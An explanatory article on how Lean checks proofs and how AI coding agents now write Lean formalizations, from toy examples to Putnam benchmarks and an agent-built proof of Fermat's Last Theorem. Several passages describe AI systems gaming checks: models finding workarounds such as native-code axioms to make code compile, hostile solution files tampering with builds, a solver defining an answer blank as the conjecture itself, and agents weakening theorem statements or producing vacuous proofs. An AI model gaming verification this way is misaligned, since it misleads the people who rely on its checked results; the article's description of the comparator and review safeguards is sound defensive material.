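# AI agents and the Lean proof assistant: verifying research results, and what a checked proof adds to trust

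## How Lean checks a proof, and what has to be trusted

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. It represents definitions, statements and proofs as code and checks every step mechanically. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 at Microsoft, and a nonprofit, the Lean FRO, now develops it as open-source software. Mathematicians use it to check theorems, and engineers at companies such as Amazon use it to prove that programs meet their specifications. For most of Lean's history, writing a Lean proof of a research result took experts months or years, so few results had one. Since 2025, general-purpose language models have become able to write the code for such proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) points colleagues to instructions that let anyone who subscribes to a leading model check their own paper.

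People announcing new mathematics now often add that the proof "is checked in Lean". How much this should increase trust in the proof depends on a few mechanisms, which small examples can show.

Proof assistants are decades older than language models. Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) came before Lean, and mathematicians used them for a few celebrated projects: the four-colour theorem and the odd-order theorem in Coq, and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres in HOL Light and Isabelle. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the Kepler project took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script. Hales had proved the conjecture and led the effort to formalize it. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a separate mathematical library, from parts of Lean's core library. Lean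 has since become the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

### Definitions, statements and proofs

A definition in Lean gives a name to a piece of mathematics. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of odd numbers. With slightly different names, the definition reads:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1
```

For each natural number m, this introduces the statement that some k exists with m = 2k + 1. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers and `Prop` the type of statements. Nothing in the line computes whether a number is odd. `IsOdd 3` and `IsOdd 4` are both legitimate statements, and only the first has a proof:

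```
theorem three_is_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The formal statement, the code that fixes what the theorem claims, is between the colon and the sign `:=`. The proof comes after it. Here the proof gives 1 as the value for k and tells Lean to confirm by calculation that 3 = 2·1 + 1. If the 1 is replaced with 2, Lean rejects the line, because 2·2 + 1 is 5, not 3.

Longer theorems have the same layout, with variables and hypotheses in brackets before the colon. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, point out that learning to read such statements takes far less time than learning to write proofs. People who rely on AI-written code can therefore find out what a proof proves even if they could not write it themselves.

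### What the kernel does

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. "If P then Q" is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q. "For all x, P(x)" is the type of functions that produce, for each x, a proof of P(x). Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the type its author declared, much as a compiler rejects a program that uses text as a number. The kernel is the part of Lean that does this check and so decides whether to accept a proof. Its reference version is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026).

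Hardly anyone writes these expressions, called proof terms, by hand. People instead write tactics, which are short commands that each change what remains to be proved and build a piece of the proof term in the background. Some tactics run long searches. Tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term. According to the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. A language model that writes tactics doesn't have to be reliable either, for the same reason. Freer and Subramanian compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography. The search for it can be complicated and erratic, as long as a small checker examines the result.

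### A failing step and its repair

Most attempts at a tactic proof fail somewhere, and Lean's report of the failure helps a person or an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) continue. The following example adapts an exercise from *Interlude*, a chapter of Lean's official programming textbook. It defines addition from scratch by recursion on the second number, so that m + 0 is m, and m + (k + 1) is one more than m + k. The equation m + 0 = m then holds by definition, but 0 + k = k needs a proof.

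```
def plus : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | m, 0     => m
  | m, k + 1 => plus m k + 1

theorem zero_plus (k : Nat) : plus 0 k = k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    unfold plus
```

The proof goes by induction on k. For k = 0 both sides compute to 0, and the tactic `rfl` (for "reflexivity") finishes the case. In the other case the author may assume the claim for n, under the name `ih` (for "induction hypothesis"), and must prove it for n + 1. The tactic `unfold` replaces `plus` with its definition, and there the attempt stops. Lean reports an error:

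```
unsolved goals
case succ
n : Nat
ih : plus 0 n = n
⊢ plus 0 n + 1 = n + 1
```

Below the words "unsolved goals" is a proof state. It names the case, lists the facts available at that point, and gives the open goal after the symbol `⊢`. The missing step is easy to see. The goal contains `plus 0 n`, and the hypothesis `ih` equates that with n. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces the left side of a known equation with the right side, so one more line repairs the proof:

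```
  | succ n ih =>
    unfold plus
    rw [ih]
```

The goal turns into n + 1 = n + 1, which `rw` closes without further help, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

In this case the code was incomplete but the mathematics was fine. Sometimes the mathematics is wrong. De Moura says that the mathematician Terence Tao, while formalizing one of his own papers, could not get a tactic for linear inequalities to prove a step. The step needed n − 3 to be positive, but Tao had only n > 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper.

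### Mathlib, sorry and the axioms

Researchers using Lean build on Mathlib, the main community library, rather than defining basic concepts such as addition themselves. By Hales's count, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in about 2.5 million lines of code, and more than 700 people have contributed to it. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library. People review what goes into Mathlib, so its definitions deserve more confidence than those in a file an AI system has just written. But Mathlib has gaps. Freer and Subramanian note that projects at the research frontier routinely have to build missing parts before they can state their target theorem.

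Lean lets an author leave out part of a proof by writing `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof of any statement. Lean accepts the file but issues a warning. An author planning a large proof can state twenty lemmas with `sorry`, confirm that together they imply the theorem, and then prove them one at a time. The file is unfinished until every `sorry` is gone, and a remaining `sorry` can be far from the theorem that depends on it. In the usual editor, two blue ticks beside a theorem show that the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even when a lemma the theorem depends on still contains a `sorry`.

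The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, brings such gaps to light. An axiom in Lean is something that the code postulates without proof. Lean tracks the axioms on which each proof depends, directly or through its lemmas, and it counts a `sorry` among them under the name `sorryAx`. For a typical finished theorem that uses Mathlib, the output looks like this:

```
'my_theorem' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
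```

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any nonempty collection without specifying which, so a proof can show that something exists without giving an example. `Quot.sound` allows mathematicians to build new objects by treating equivalent old ones as equal. For example, they can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, where (a, b) stands for a − b, so that (5, 3) and (4, 2) become the same integer.

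Any other name in the list needs an explanation. An author can write `axiom shortcut : 1 = 2`, which makes every statement provable. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* makes clear that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean can only list the axiom for an auditor to see. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on the output of compiled code. Freer and Subramanian write that this can be 10,000 times faster than calculation inside the kernel, but that the compiler then has to be right as well. They also warn that a language model whose task is to produce code that compiles will find workarounds of this kind even if it has no intention to deceive.

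### A false statement that compiles

A clean list of axioms leaves open whether the theorem is the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a miniature example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that, for any exponent n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A first try at the formal statement, under a name that gives the game away, might be:

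```
import Mathlib

def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This compiles. The symbols have meanings, the types fit together, and defining a statement carries no promise that the statement is true. But `ℕ`, the natural numbers, includes 0 in Lean. Take a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and the two sides are equal where the statement requires them to differ. So the statement is false, and its negation has a short proof:

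```
theorem fermatWrong_is_false : ¬ FermatWrong :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes `FermatWrong` and applies it to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 3. The arithmetic tactic `norm_num` then confirms that 3 ≤ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts `FermatWrong`.

Ruling out the case in which all three numbers are zero would not be enough, since a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a counterexample too. The corrected statement requires both a and b to be positive:

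```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

There is no need for a separate condition on c, because the left side is positive and the right side would be 0 if c were 0.

Buzzard's slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the faulty version and anyone who tried would discover the mistake. Slips that leave a faulty statement provable are worse. Suppose the author had typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is below 0, so the hypothesis could never hold, the statement would be vacuously true, and an agent could prove it in one line. The kernel would accept that proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. Liehr and colleagues used a game to train their research group to spot such errors. A language model wrote a theorem in Lean twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find which version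 was wrong and why.

### The comparator

The discussion so far assumes an honest, if careless, author. The manual gives different advice for code that may have been written to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean builds it, so a hostile file could tamper with other files, change notation to give a familiar-looking statement a different meaning, or register a theorem without passing it to the kernel.

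A tool called the comparator guards against this. The Lean FRO built it to support the AIMO competitions, which needed a dependable way to judge Lean proofs from language models. According to its documentation, *Comparator*, the person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file, which contains the formal statement with a `sorry` in place of the proof. This file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The other party, whom nobody has to trust, supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to compare and lists the permitted axioms, normally the standard three.

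The comparator builds both files in a sandbox, where running code may read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere. It exports the results as data and does the remaining work outside the sandbox, where the solution's own programs no longer run. It compares the two versions of the statement along with every definition that the statement uses, looks up the axioms behind the proof, and feeds the exported solution to the kernel. If all this succeeds, and if the assumptions about the challenge file and the sandbox hold, the tool guarantees that:

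- the solution proves the same statement as the one in the challenge file;
- the proof uses no axioms outside the permitted list;
- the kernel accepts the proof.

The comparator now comes with Lean as the command `lake comparator`. For suspect code, the manual recommends a stricter setting that runs several independently written kernels. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems, uses the comparator to judge every submission.

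A challenge still needs a person, or at least a second judge, to check the solution when it leaves a blank for an answer as well as for a proof. For example, the solver might have to supply a statement called `Answer` and prove that a certain conjecture holds exactly when `Answer` does. The solver is expected to fill in "true" or "false", but can instead define `Answer` to be the conjecture and prove in one step that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. This solution passes every automatic check without showing whether the conjecture is true. The documentation therefore calls for an additional verifier whenever a challenge contains such a blank.

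### The chain of trust

The kernel's acceptance applies only to the exact code it checked. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI work on formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), acceptance establishes that a particular statement follows within a declared logic, with its axioms and dependencies. Four links connect the accepted code to the theorem and the argument in a paper.

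The first is statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement, with all its definitions, has to mean what the original theorem means. No kernel can check this, and even sound definitions can mislead. Freer and Subramanian discuss a Mathlib lemma that gives the derivative of xᵖ as p·xᵖ⁻¹ with no conditions attached. The square root (p = ½) has no derivative at x = 0, but Lean assigns it the value 0 there by convention. By another convention p·xᵖ⁻¹ also equals 0 there, so the lemma is true. A reader who took it at face value would think that the graph of the square root is flat at 0, when it is vertical. A careful reader can catch this in one lemma, but it is much harder when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

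The axioms a proof uses must also be ones that a mathematician would accept. Lean's logic differs in form from the set theory that most mathematicians learn, but Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts ordinary mathematics therefore has little reason to object to Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that uses a custom axiom can be trusted only as far as that axiom can.

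The checker also has to work correctly. A soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false, would undermine every other assurance. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three such bugs in the kernel, all found with AI testing, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference. External checkers can provide a second check. Someone who uses the comparator also relies on its sandbox and on the computer it runs on.

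The last link is between the Lean proof and the written proof, the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization, the translation of written mathematics into Lean by an AI system. In the first, the formal statement is already correct and the system has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate a whole text faithfully, including the arguments. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct, because the proof Lean accepts can differ from the written one.

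The toy theorem above shows how this happens. Suppose an article proves 0 + k = k in one sentence by saying that the order of addition doesn't matter, but its proof of that fact relies on 0 + k = k. An agent formalizing the article couldn't reproduce this circular argument in Lean, but it could prove the theorem by induction instead, and the kernel would accept that proof. The theorem would then be beyond reasonable doubt, even though the article's own argument would still be circular.

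## Numina-Lean-Agent: a general coding agent that works with Lean

Most AI systems that now write Lean proofs are coding agents, products made for ordinary programming that read and edit files and run commands. Their skill at proofs surprised people who knew Lean well. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post by a researcher at Galois, a company that works on software verification, describes an early attempt. The researcher had tried models trained to prove Lean theorems and found them little help, because proving a stated theorem is only one part of formalizing a paper. The others are thinking through the concepts, expressing them in Lean's types, breaking large theorems into lemmas, and finding out why Lean has rejected something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could attempt all five tasks.

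The agent got about halfway through a 2009 paper on concurrent programs, in 2,535 lines of Lean, with the researcher directing it step by step. The researcher thought the work would have gone faster by hand. Rare conceptual mistakes that produced no error message took up the most time, because the agent wrote its misunderstandings into comments and relied on them later. About halfway through, the researcher installed a package that let the agent query proof states, and the agent's proofs became noticeably better.

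In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (January 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a full system from the same two components. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, connected it to the package and a few other tools, and let it choose which tool to use at each step. They did not train a model of their own.

### The parts of the system

The agent uses its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The most important tool, Lean-LSP-MCP, connects to Lean's language server, the program that sends errors and proof states to a code editor. It lets the agent see the open goal at a given line, read Lean's error messages, compile a fragment separately, or try several tactics at the same point and compare the results. An agent without these functions has to guess the proof state between builds.

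The agent has three search tools for finding existing theorems. One searches the current project, Loogle searches Mathlib, and LeanDex takes a description in plain language and searches several Lean libraries by meaning. Language models often cite lemmas that don't exist, and searching lets the agent check a name before using it.

The informal prover writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as both generator and verifier. The generator drafts a proof, and the verifier checks it three separate times. If any check finds a fault, the objections go back to the generator, for up to 20 rounds. The resulting proof may still be wrong, but it only serves as a plan for the Lean code, which the kernel checks. When Claude Code is stuck, it can also use the discussion partner, a tool for describing the problem to another language model and asking for ideas.

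### One lemma through the loop

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) contains a complete record of an agent, AxProverBase, proving a small theorem. AxProverBase is much simpler than Numina-Lean-Agent but follows the same cycle of writing, compiling and repairing. The theorem is about two elements a and b of a ring, a number system in which ab and ba may differ. If ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b².

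The agent's plan was correct. Expanding (a + b)² gives a² + ab + ba + b², and the two middle terms cancel. In Lean, the agent called `ring_nf`, a tactic that simplifies algebraic expressions, and then tried to replace ab + ba with 0. The build failed. Lean reported that `ring_nf` had made no progress in one place and that ab + ba did not appear in the goal, which was still (a + b)² = a² + b². The tactic had expanded nothing because it only works where multiplication commutes.

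Before the next attempt, the agent wrote itself a short note. The note recorded the cause of the failure, the need to expand the squares by hand, and the names of some lemmas that might do it. The agent then searched Mathlib twice. The results were mostly about binary arithmetic and polynomials and did not include the basic laws it wanted, so it used the names in its notes. This time the code compiled. The half of the proof that deals with (a + b)², slightly adapted, reads:

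```
theorem square_of_sum {R : Type*} [Ring R] (a b : R)
    (h : a * b = -(b * a)) : (a + b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have cross : a * b + b * a = 0 := by rw [h, neg_add_cancel]
  rw [sq (a + b), add_mul, mul_add, mul_add, add_assoc]
  rw [← add_assoc (a * b), cross, zero_add, sq a, sq b]
```

The `have` line proves that the cross terms add up to 0. The next line turns (a + b)² into a product, multiplies it out and begins to move the brackets. The last line brings ab and ba together, replaces their sum with 0, drops the 0, and writes a² and b² as products so the two sides match. A language model then compared the theorem with the original, checked for a leftover `sorry` or other tricks, and approved the proof.

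The agent can fail to prove a harder lemma even after dozens of such rounds, and then it has to split the problem or change the plan. Numina-Lean-Agent repeatedly got stuck on one lemma in problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. Liu and colleagues suspected that the record of earlier attempts had grown so long that the model no longer followed its instructions. They gave the lemma to a separate subagent that worked on nothing else. The subagent asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for an informal hint, tried to turn the hint into Lean, and could repeat this until Lean accepted the proof.

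### Twelve Putnam problems

The Putnam is a yearly 12-problem math competition for undergraduates in North America. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 of the 2025 problems in Lean. AxiomProver, a closed system from the company Axiom Math, had already done the same. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built with components trained for Lean, had solved ten.

Liu and colleagues took the formal statements from an earlier project, so the agent did not have to translate the problems. It could not search the web and did one thing at a time. Its approximate budget was $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, or $1,800 in total. The quickest proofs took half an hour, and A5 took 34 hours.

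The agent solved only four problems without the informal prover and 11 with it, and the subagent then added A5. On problem B4, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using the informal prover. Revising one draft in response to criticism led to a complete Lean proof within five rounds, while writing a new draft each time had not produced one after ten. This comparison covers a single problem, but larger experiments by other groups also suggest that revision works better.

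### The Brascamp–Lieb theorem

Competition problems have short statements that need few definitions. To test the agent on research, Liu and colleagues chose a November 2025 preprint that one of them had co-written. The preprint is about the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound the integral of a product of functions in terms of the size of each function. The mathematician, the agent and a Lean expert worked on it intermittently for less than two weeks and produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean.

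They organized the work around a blueprint, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas and how they depend on each other. When Claude Code had tried to prove large theorems directly, it often chose awkward formulations and ran into dead ends. The agent revised the blueprint as it went, changing a lemma or inserting another before it when Lean's feedback showed that a step was wrong, too vague or too large. It added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. The two people also wrote hints and edited the blueprint, and Liu and colleagues don't report how far the agent would have got alone.

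Lean has separate types for real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, and a proof has to convert between them explicitly. The agent failed completely on one such conversion, which had little to do with the mathematics and which a mathematician working on paper would hardly notice. It finished the proof only after a workflow change that handled the conversions in advance.

The agent could also correct a false statement. In one lemma about the zero-dimensional case, it found that the inequality required the parameter β to be 0 and added this as a hypothesis. Earlier provers could at best try to prove a statement and its negation in parallel. But an agent that may change statements can also replace the intended theorem with an easier one, so someone has to review its changes. Experienced Mathlib contributors also found the agent's proofs long and low-level, and people were still simplifying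 the Brascamp–Lieb code when the paper appeared.

### LEAP: checking the plan before the lemmas

A blueprint can have a flaw that appears only after all the lemmas are proved, when they turn out not to imply the theorem. Google's LEAP system (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) rules this out. It first tries to prove a goal directly, by writing an informal proof, translating it into Lean and revising the code in response to errors. If this fails, LEAP proposes lemmas and writes a proof of the goal that uses them, with `sorry` allowed only in the lemmas. It adopts the plan only if Lean accepts this sketch.

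One olympiad problem that LEAP solved starts with an endless list of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, in which c₀ is not 0. The task is to show that for some k the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k different real roots. LEAP defined K as c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chose k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. Its sketch relied on four unproved lemmas:

- if the polynomial does not have fewer than k roots, it has exactly k, and its degree is k;
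- if it has exactly k roots and degree k, and k is at least 2, then k ≤ K;
- the chosen k is at least 2;
- the chosen k is greater than K.

If the claim fails for this k, the first three lemmas give k ≤ K, which contradicts the fourth. Lean could confirm this reasoning before any of the four lemmas was proved. Most of the mathematical difficulty is in the second lemma, which LEAP could then work on separately.

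LEAP keeps its goals and lemmas in a graph. A goal may have several alternative plans, and proving every lemma in any one of them is enough. A lemma proved for one plan is available to all the others. LEAP rejects plans in which a lemma depends on itself.

Lean can confirm that a plan would work but not that it makes the problem easier, so a second language model judges whether the proposed lemmas are simpler than the goal. When Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer and ran LEAP on Putnam problem A5, LEAP failed in all eight attempts, whereas the full system had needed two. In one failed attempt, the agent created a new lemma by replacing a term with its definition, then reversed the replacement and returned to the original statement. Lean accepted each step, and the agent repeated them until its budget ran out.

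To compare systems, Kung and colleagues created a benchmark called Lean-IMO-Bench, for which Lean experts wrote formal statements of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. The table shows how many problems each system solved. The first two systems had 128 independent attempts at each problem, and the others had two full runs.

| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total |
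|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no feedback | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from under 10% to 70%. Gemini solved about 2% of the problems on an average single attempt, which fits the lower figure, but it solved 12% with 128 attempts and no agent. The rise is large by either measure. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory but only two of the 14 in geometry, which is known to be awkward to express in Lean.

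The two rows for Numina-Lean-Agent show that it solved little more than half as many problems with Gemini as with Opus, so much depends on the model. The harness, the software around the model, also matters, since LEAP solved twice as many problems as Numina-Lean-Agent when both used Gemini. When Kung and colleagues removed LEAP's memory of lemmas from other branches of its search, its score fell from 70% to 57%.

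### What refinement, memory and search contribute

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase to find out which component of a system is responsible for its results. Comparisons between finished systems can't show this because too much differs at once. They started with a bare model, Claude Opus 4.5, added one component at a time, and tested each version on 100 problems drawn at random from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 older Putnam problems in Lean.

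The bare models tested, given 20 independent attempts per problem, proved about 5% of the theorems. More attempts helped only with the easier ones. Refinement, showing the model its last attempt and Lean's errors, brought the largest gain of any component. But an agent that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat earlier mistakes, and its progress slowed.

Memory brought the second largest gain. Requena and colleagues tried two kinds. One showed the model its last five attempts in full, and the other let it keep a page of notes, like the note about `ring_nf` above. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower cost. Search tools came third and helped much less.

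The full system made 53% fewer errors from wrong names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version with feedback alone, while nearly the same number of attempts ended with an unsolved goal. The agent was putting less of its effort into Lean's language and more into the proof itself.

Requena and colleagues added search last, so they measured only what it contributes to an agent that already has feedback and memory. They also gave the agent web search, and solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, so their results are better evidence about writing Lean than about finding proofs. Still, feedback also mattered more than search in a similar test of a model trained for Lean. *OProver* (2026) reports that removing compiler feedback hurt performance most, and that also removing retrieval of earlier proofs lowered the larger version's scores by only another 0.5 to 1.7 percentage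 points.

Refinement also needs a reasonable starting point. In the *Prover Agent* (2025) experiments, independent attempts stopped producing new proofs after about 80 samples, but refining the results of 50 or 100 attempts produced more. When the system made only one or ten drafts before refining, it did worse than with independent attempts alone, even after 100 rounds of repair.

### Why general models overtook trained provers

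Until 2025, the usual way to build a prover was to train a model on many Lean proofs. Such a model is good at writing a complete proof of a stated theorem in one go. Kung and colleagues tested whether it can also learn from its errors during a proof. They gave Goedel-Prover-V2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, one attempt at each basic problem, with up to 20 revisions based on feedback. Gemini solved 37% of the problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 7%. With 128 attempts and no feedback, Gemini solved 20% and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10%. Its developers had built Goedel-Prover-V2 to refine proofs using Lean's errors, so unfamiliarity with feedback can't fully explain its lower score with feedback. Kung and colleagues suggest that over many revisions, interpreting errors and keeping track of context can matter as much as skill at writing Lean, and that general models are strong at both.

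Another experiment by Kung and colleagues suggests that mathematical insight was not the main obstacle. They gave Gemini a correct written proof of each problem and asked for a Lean version in one go. It solved no more problems in 128 attempts than it had without the written proof. Numina-Lean-Agent, however, solved 11 Putnam problems with written proofs, up from four without them. The most likely explanation is that a good plan helps an agent that can correct its mistakes along the way much more than it helps a model that has to write hundreds of lines without a mistake.

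General models also need no retraining when Lean changes. New versions of Lean and Mathlib come out often, and a model trained on older code keeps using names that no longer exist. General models can also make this mistake. In AxProverBase, a third of Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts began with an import that Lean could not find, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. But switching to a newer general model takes little work, and the harness can stay the same.

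AxProverBase proved 54.7% of the theorems in the full PutnamBench in a single run, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had proved 13% with 184 attempts at each. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks, including failures. Training for Lean was still useful. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which combines such training with an agent's tools, reached 87.9% with up to ten days on a specialized chip per problem. The trained provers that fell far behind were not part of an agent.

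### The systems of November 2026

By November 2026, two more systems had taken on whole research results, which meant writing the formal statement as well as proving it. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these two jobs to different agents. One writes the formal statement and its definitions, and checks them against the original text. The statement of the main theorem then stays fixed, so the agents that prove it cannot make it easier. Like LEAP, these agents have to show in Lean that proposed lemmas imply the goal before they try to prove the lemmas. They store useful lemmas and lessons from failed attempts in a shared pool, and they ask for a review of a lemma's meaning only when it is in doubt, because reviewing every lemma would take too many resources.

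Chen and colleagues compared Turing Agent with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running each with the same two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 248 theorems with the statements supplied, Turing Agent proved about 83% with either model. Claude Code proved slightly fewer with GLM but 87% with DeepSeek. An elaborate harness no longer gave a clear advantage in proving theorems.

Turing Agent did better than Claude Code when the agents had to write the statements. It translated 57% of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science faithfully with GLM and 62% with DeepSeek, against 41% and 29% for Claude Code. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the translations, so the exact figures are uncertain. But Lean accepted at least 97% of Turing Agent's translations, so over a third of them compiled but were judged to have the wrong meaning.

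Turing Agent also completed Lean proofs of three results from a collection that OpenAI had released in October with some of the verification unfinished. For one, the agent mainly had to connect its definitions to a theorem already in OpenAI's code. The other two needed 27 and 108 auxiliary results. In the one that needed 27, about random hypergraphs, Lean ran out of time while checking a complicated sum. The agent solved this by proving, for general lists of nonnegative numbers, that the sum of those bᵢ for which aᵢ exceeds L is at most 1/L times the sum of all the products aᵢbᵢ, and then applying this fact to the complicated sum. Agents also departed from the written proofs where this made the Lean code simpler. For instance, where a proof needs some number at least as large as both A and B, an agent may choose A + B + 1 instead of the larger of the two.

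*PAPER2LEAN* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the PDF of an article, extracts every definition and result, works out which depend on which, and produces a Lean project for the whole paper. Its agents run in Codex CLI with the model GPT-5.6-Terra and use the same Lean interface as Numina-Lean-Agent. Different agents can work at the same time on items that don't depend on one another. Anthropic took this division of labour much further in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bai and colleagues processed 20 papers on mathematical optimization, using a library of background results they had prepared. Each paper took between 11 million and 275 million tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model reads or writes.

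All 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. In a smaller test on three of the papers, the cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also proved all 81 items, though it used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6-Terra. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts assigned to each paper. They judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful, but the other 21 had also passed Lean's check.

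One of the 21 had also passed the system's own check of meaning. It came from a remark that the solutions of a certain equation converge strongly if the space has the Kadec–Klee property. The remark gave no details beyond "by a similar argument", and the agent missed what the argument was about. Its Lean theorem left out the equation and its solutions. It assumed the Kadec–Klee property and concluded the same property, so the whole proof was `id`, the function that returns its input.

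## Fermat's Last Theorem: eleven days of agents and 13 million lines

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap in the version he announced in 1993. Number theorists have long accepted it, but it draws on so much modern mathematics that mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London that is funded until 2029 and aims by then only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

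According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents needed 11 days. They generated about six billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them.

### The written proof

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and an odd prime p. (The only other exponent that needs a proof is 4, which Fermat settled himself.) The numbers a, b and p define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. The proof uses the number of solutions to this equation modulo each prime ℓ, where only remainders after division by ℓ count.

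Wiles's part shows that the curve is modular. Roughly, its solution counts match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The argument starts with a form, supplied by a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, that matches the counts up to multiples of 3, and turns this into an exact match. Where the prime 3 does not work, the argument switches to 5. A theorem of Ribet then yields a much simpler kind of form, of "level 2", that still matches the counts up to multiples of p. Work by Barry Mazur supplies a technical condition that Ribet's theorem requires. But no suitable form of level 2 exists, so a, b and c cannot exist.

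Buzzard, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), estimates that the literature behind these steps runs to thousands of pages. Mathlib lacked many of the objects in it, so the agents had to define them first. They also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and from an earlier Lean proof of the theorem for "regular" primes. Buzzard points out that the agents' main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. The earlier proof covers the smaller odd primes, because every odd prime below 37 is regular.

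People contributed almost no mathematics during the run. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, sent the agents occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

### Why the first attempts failed

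The agents' first attempts began well, but Anthropic reports that the agents then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by Columbia's DAPLab, adds that they forgot which results depended on which and did the same work twice. About 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate, comes from these early attempts.

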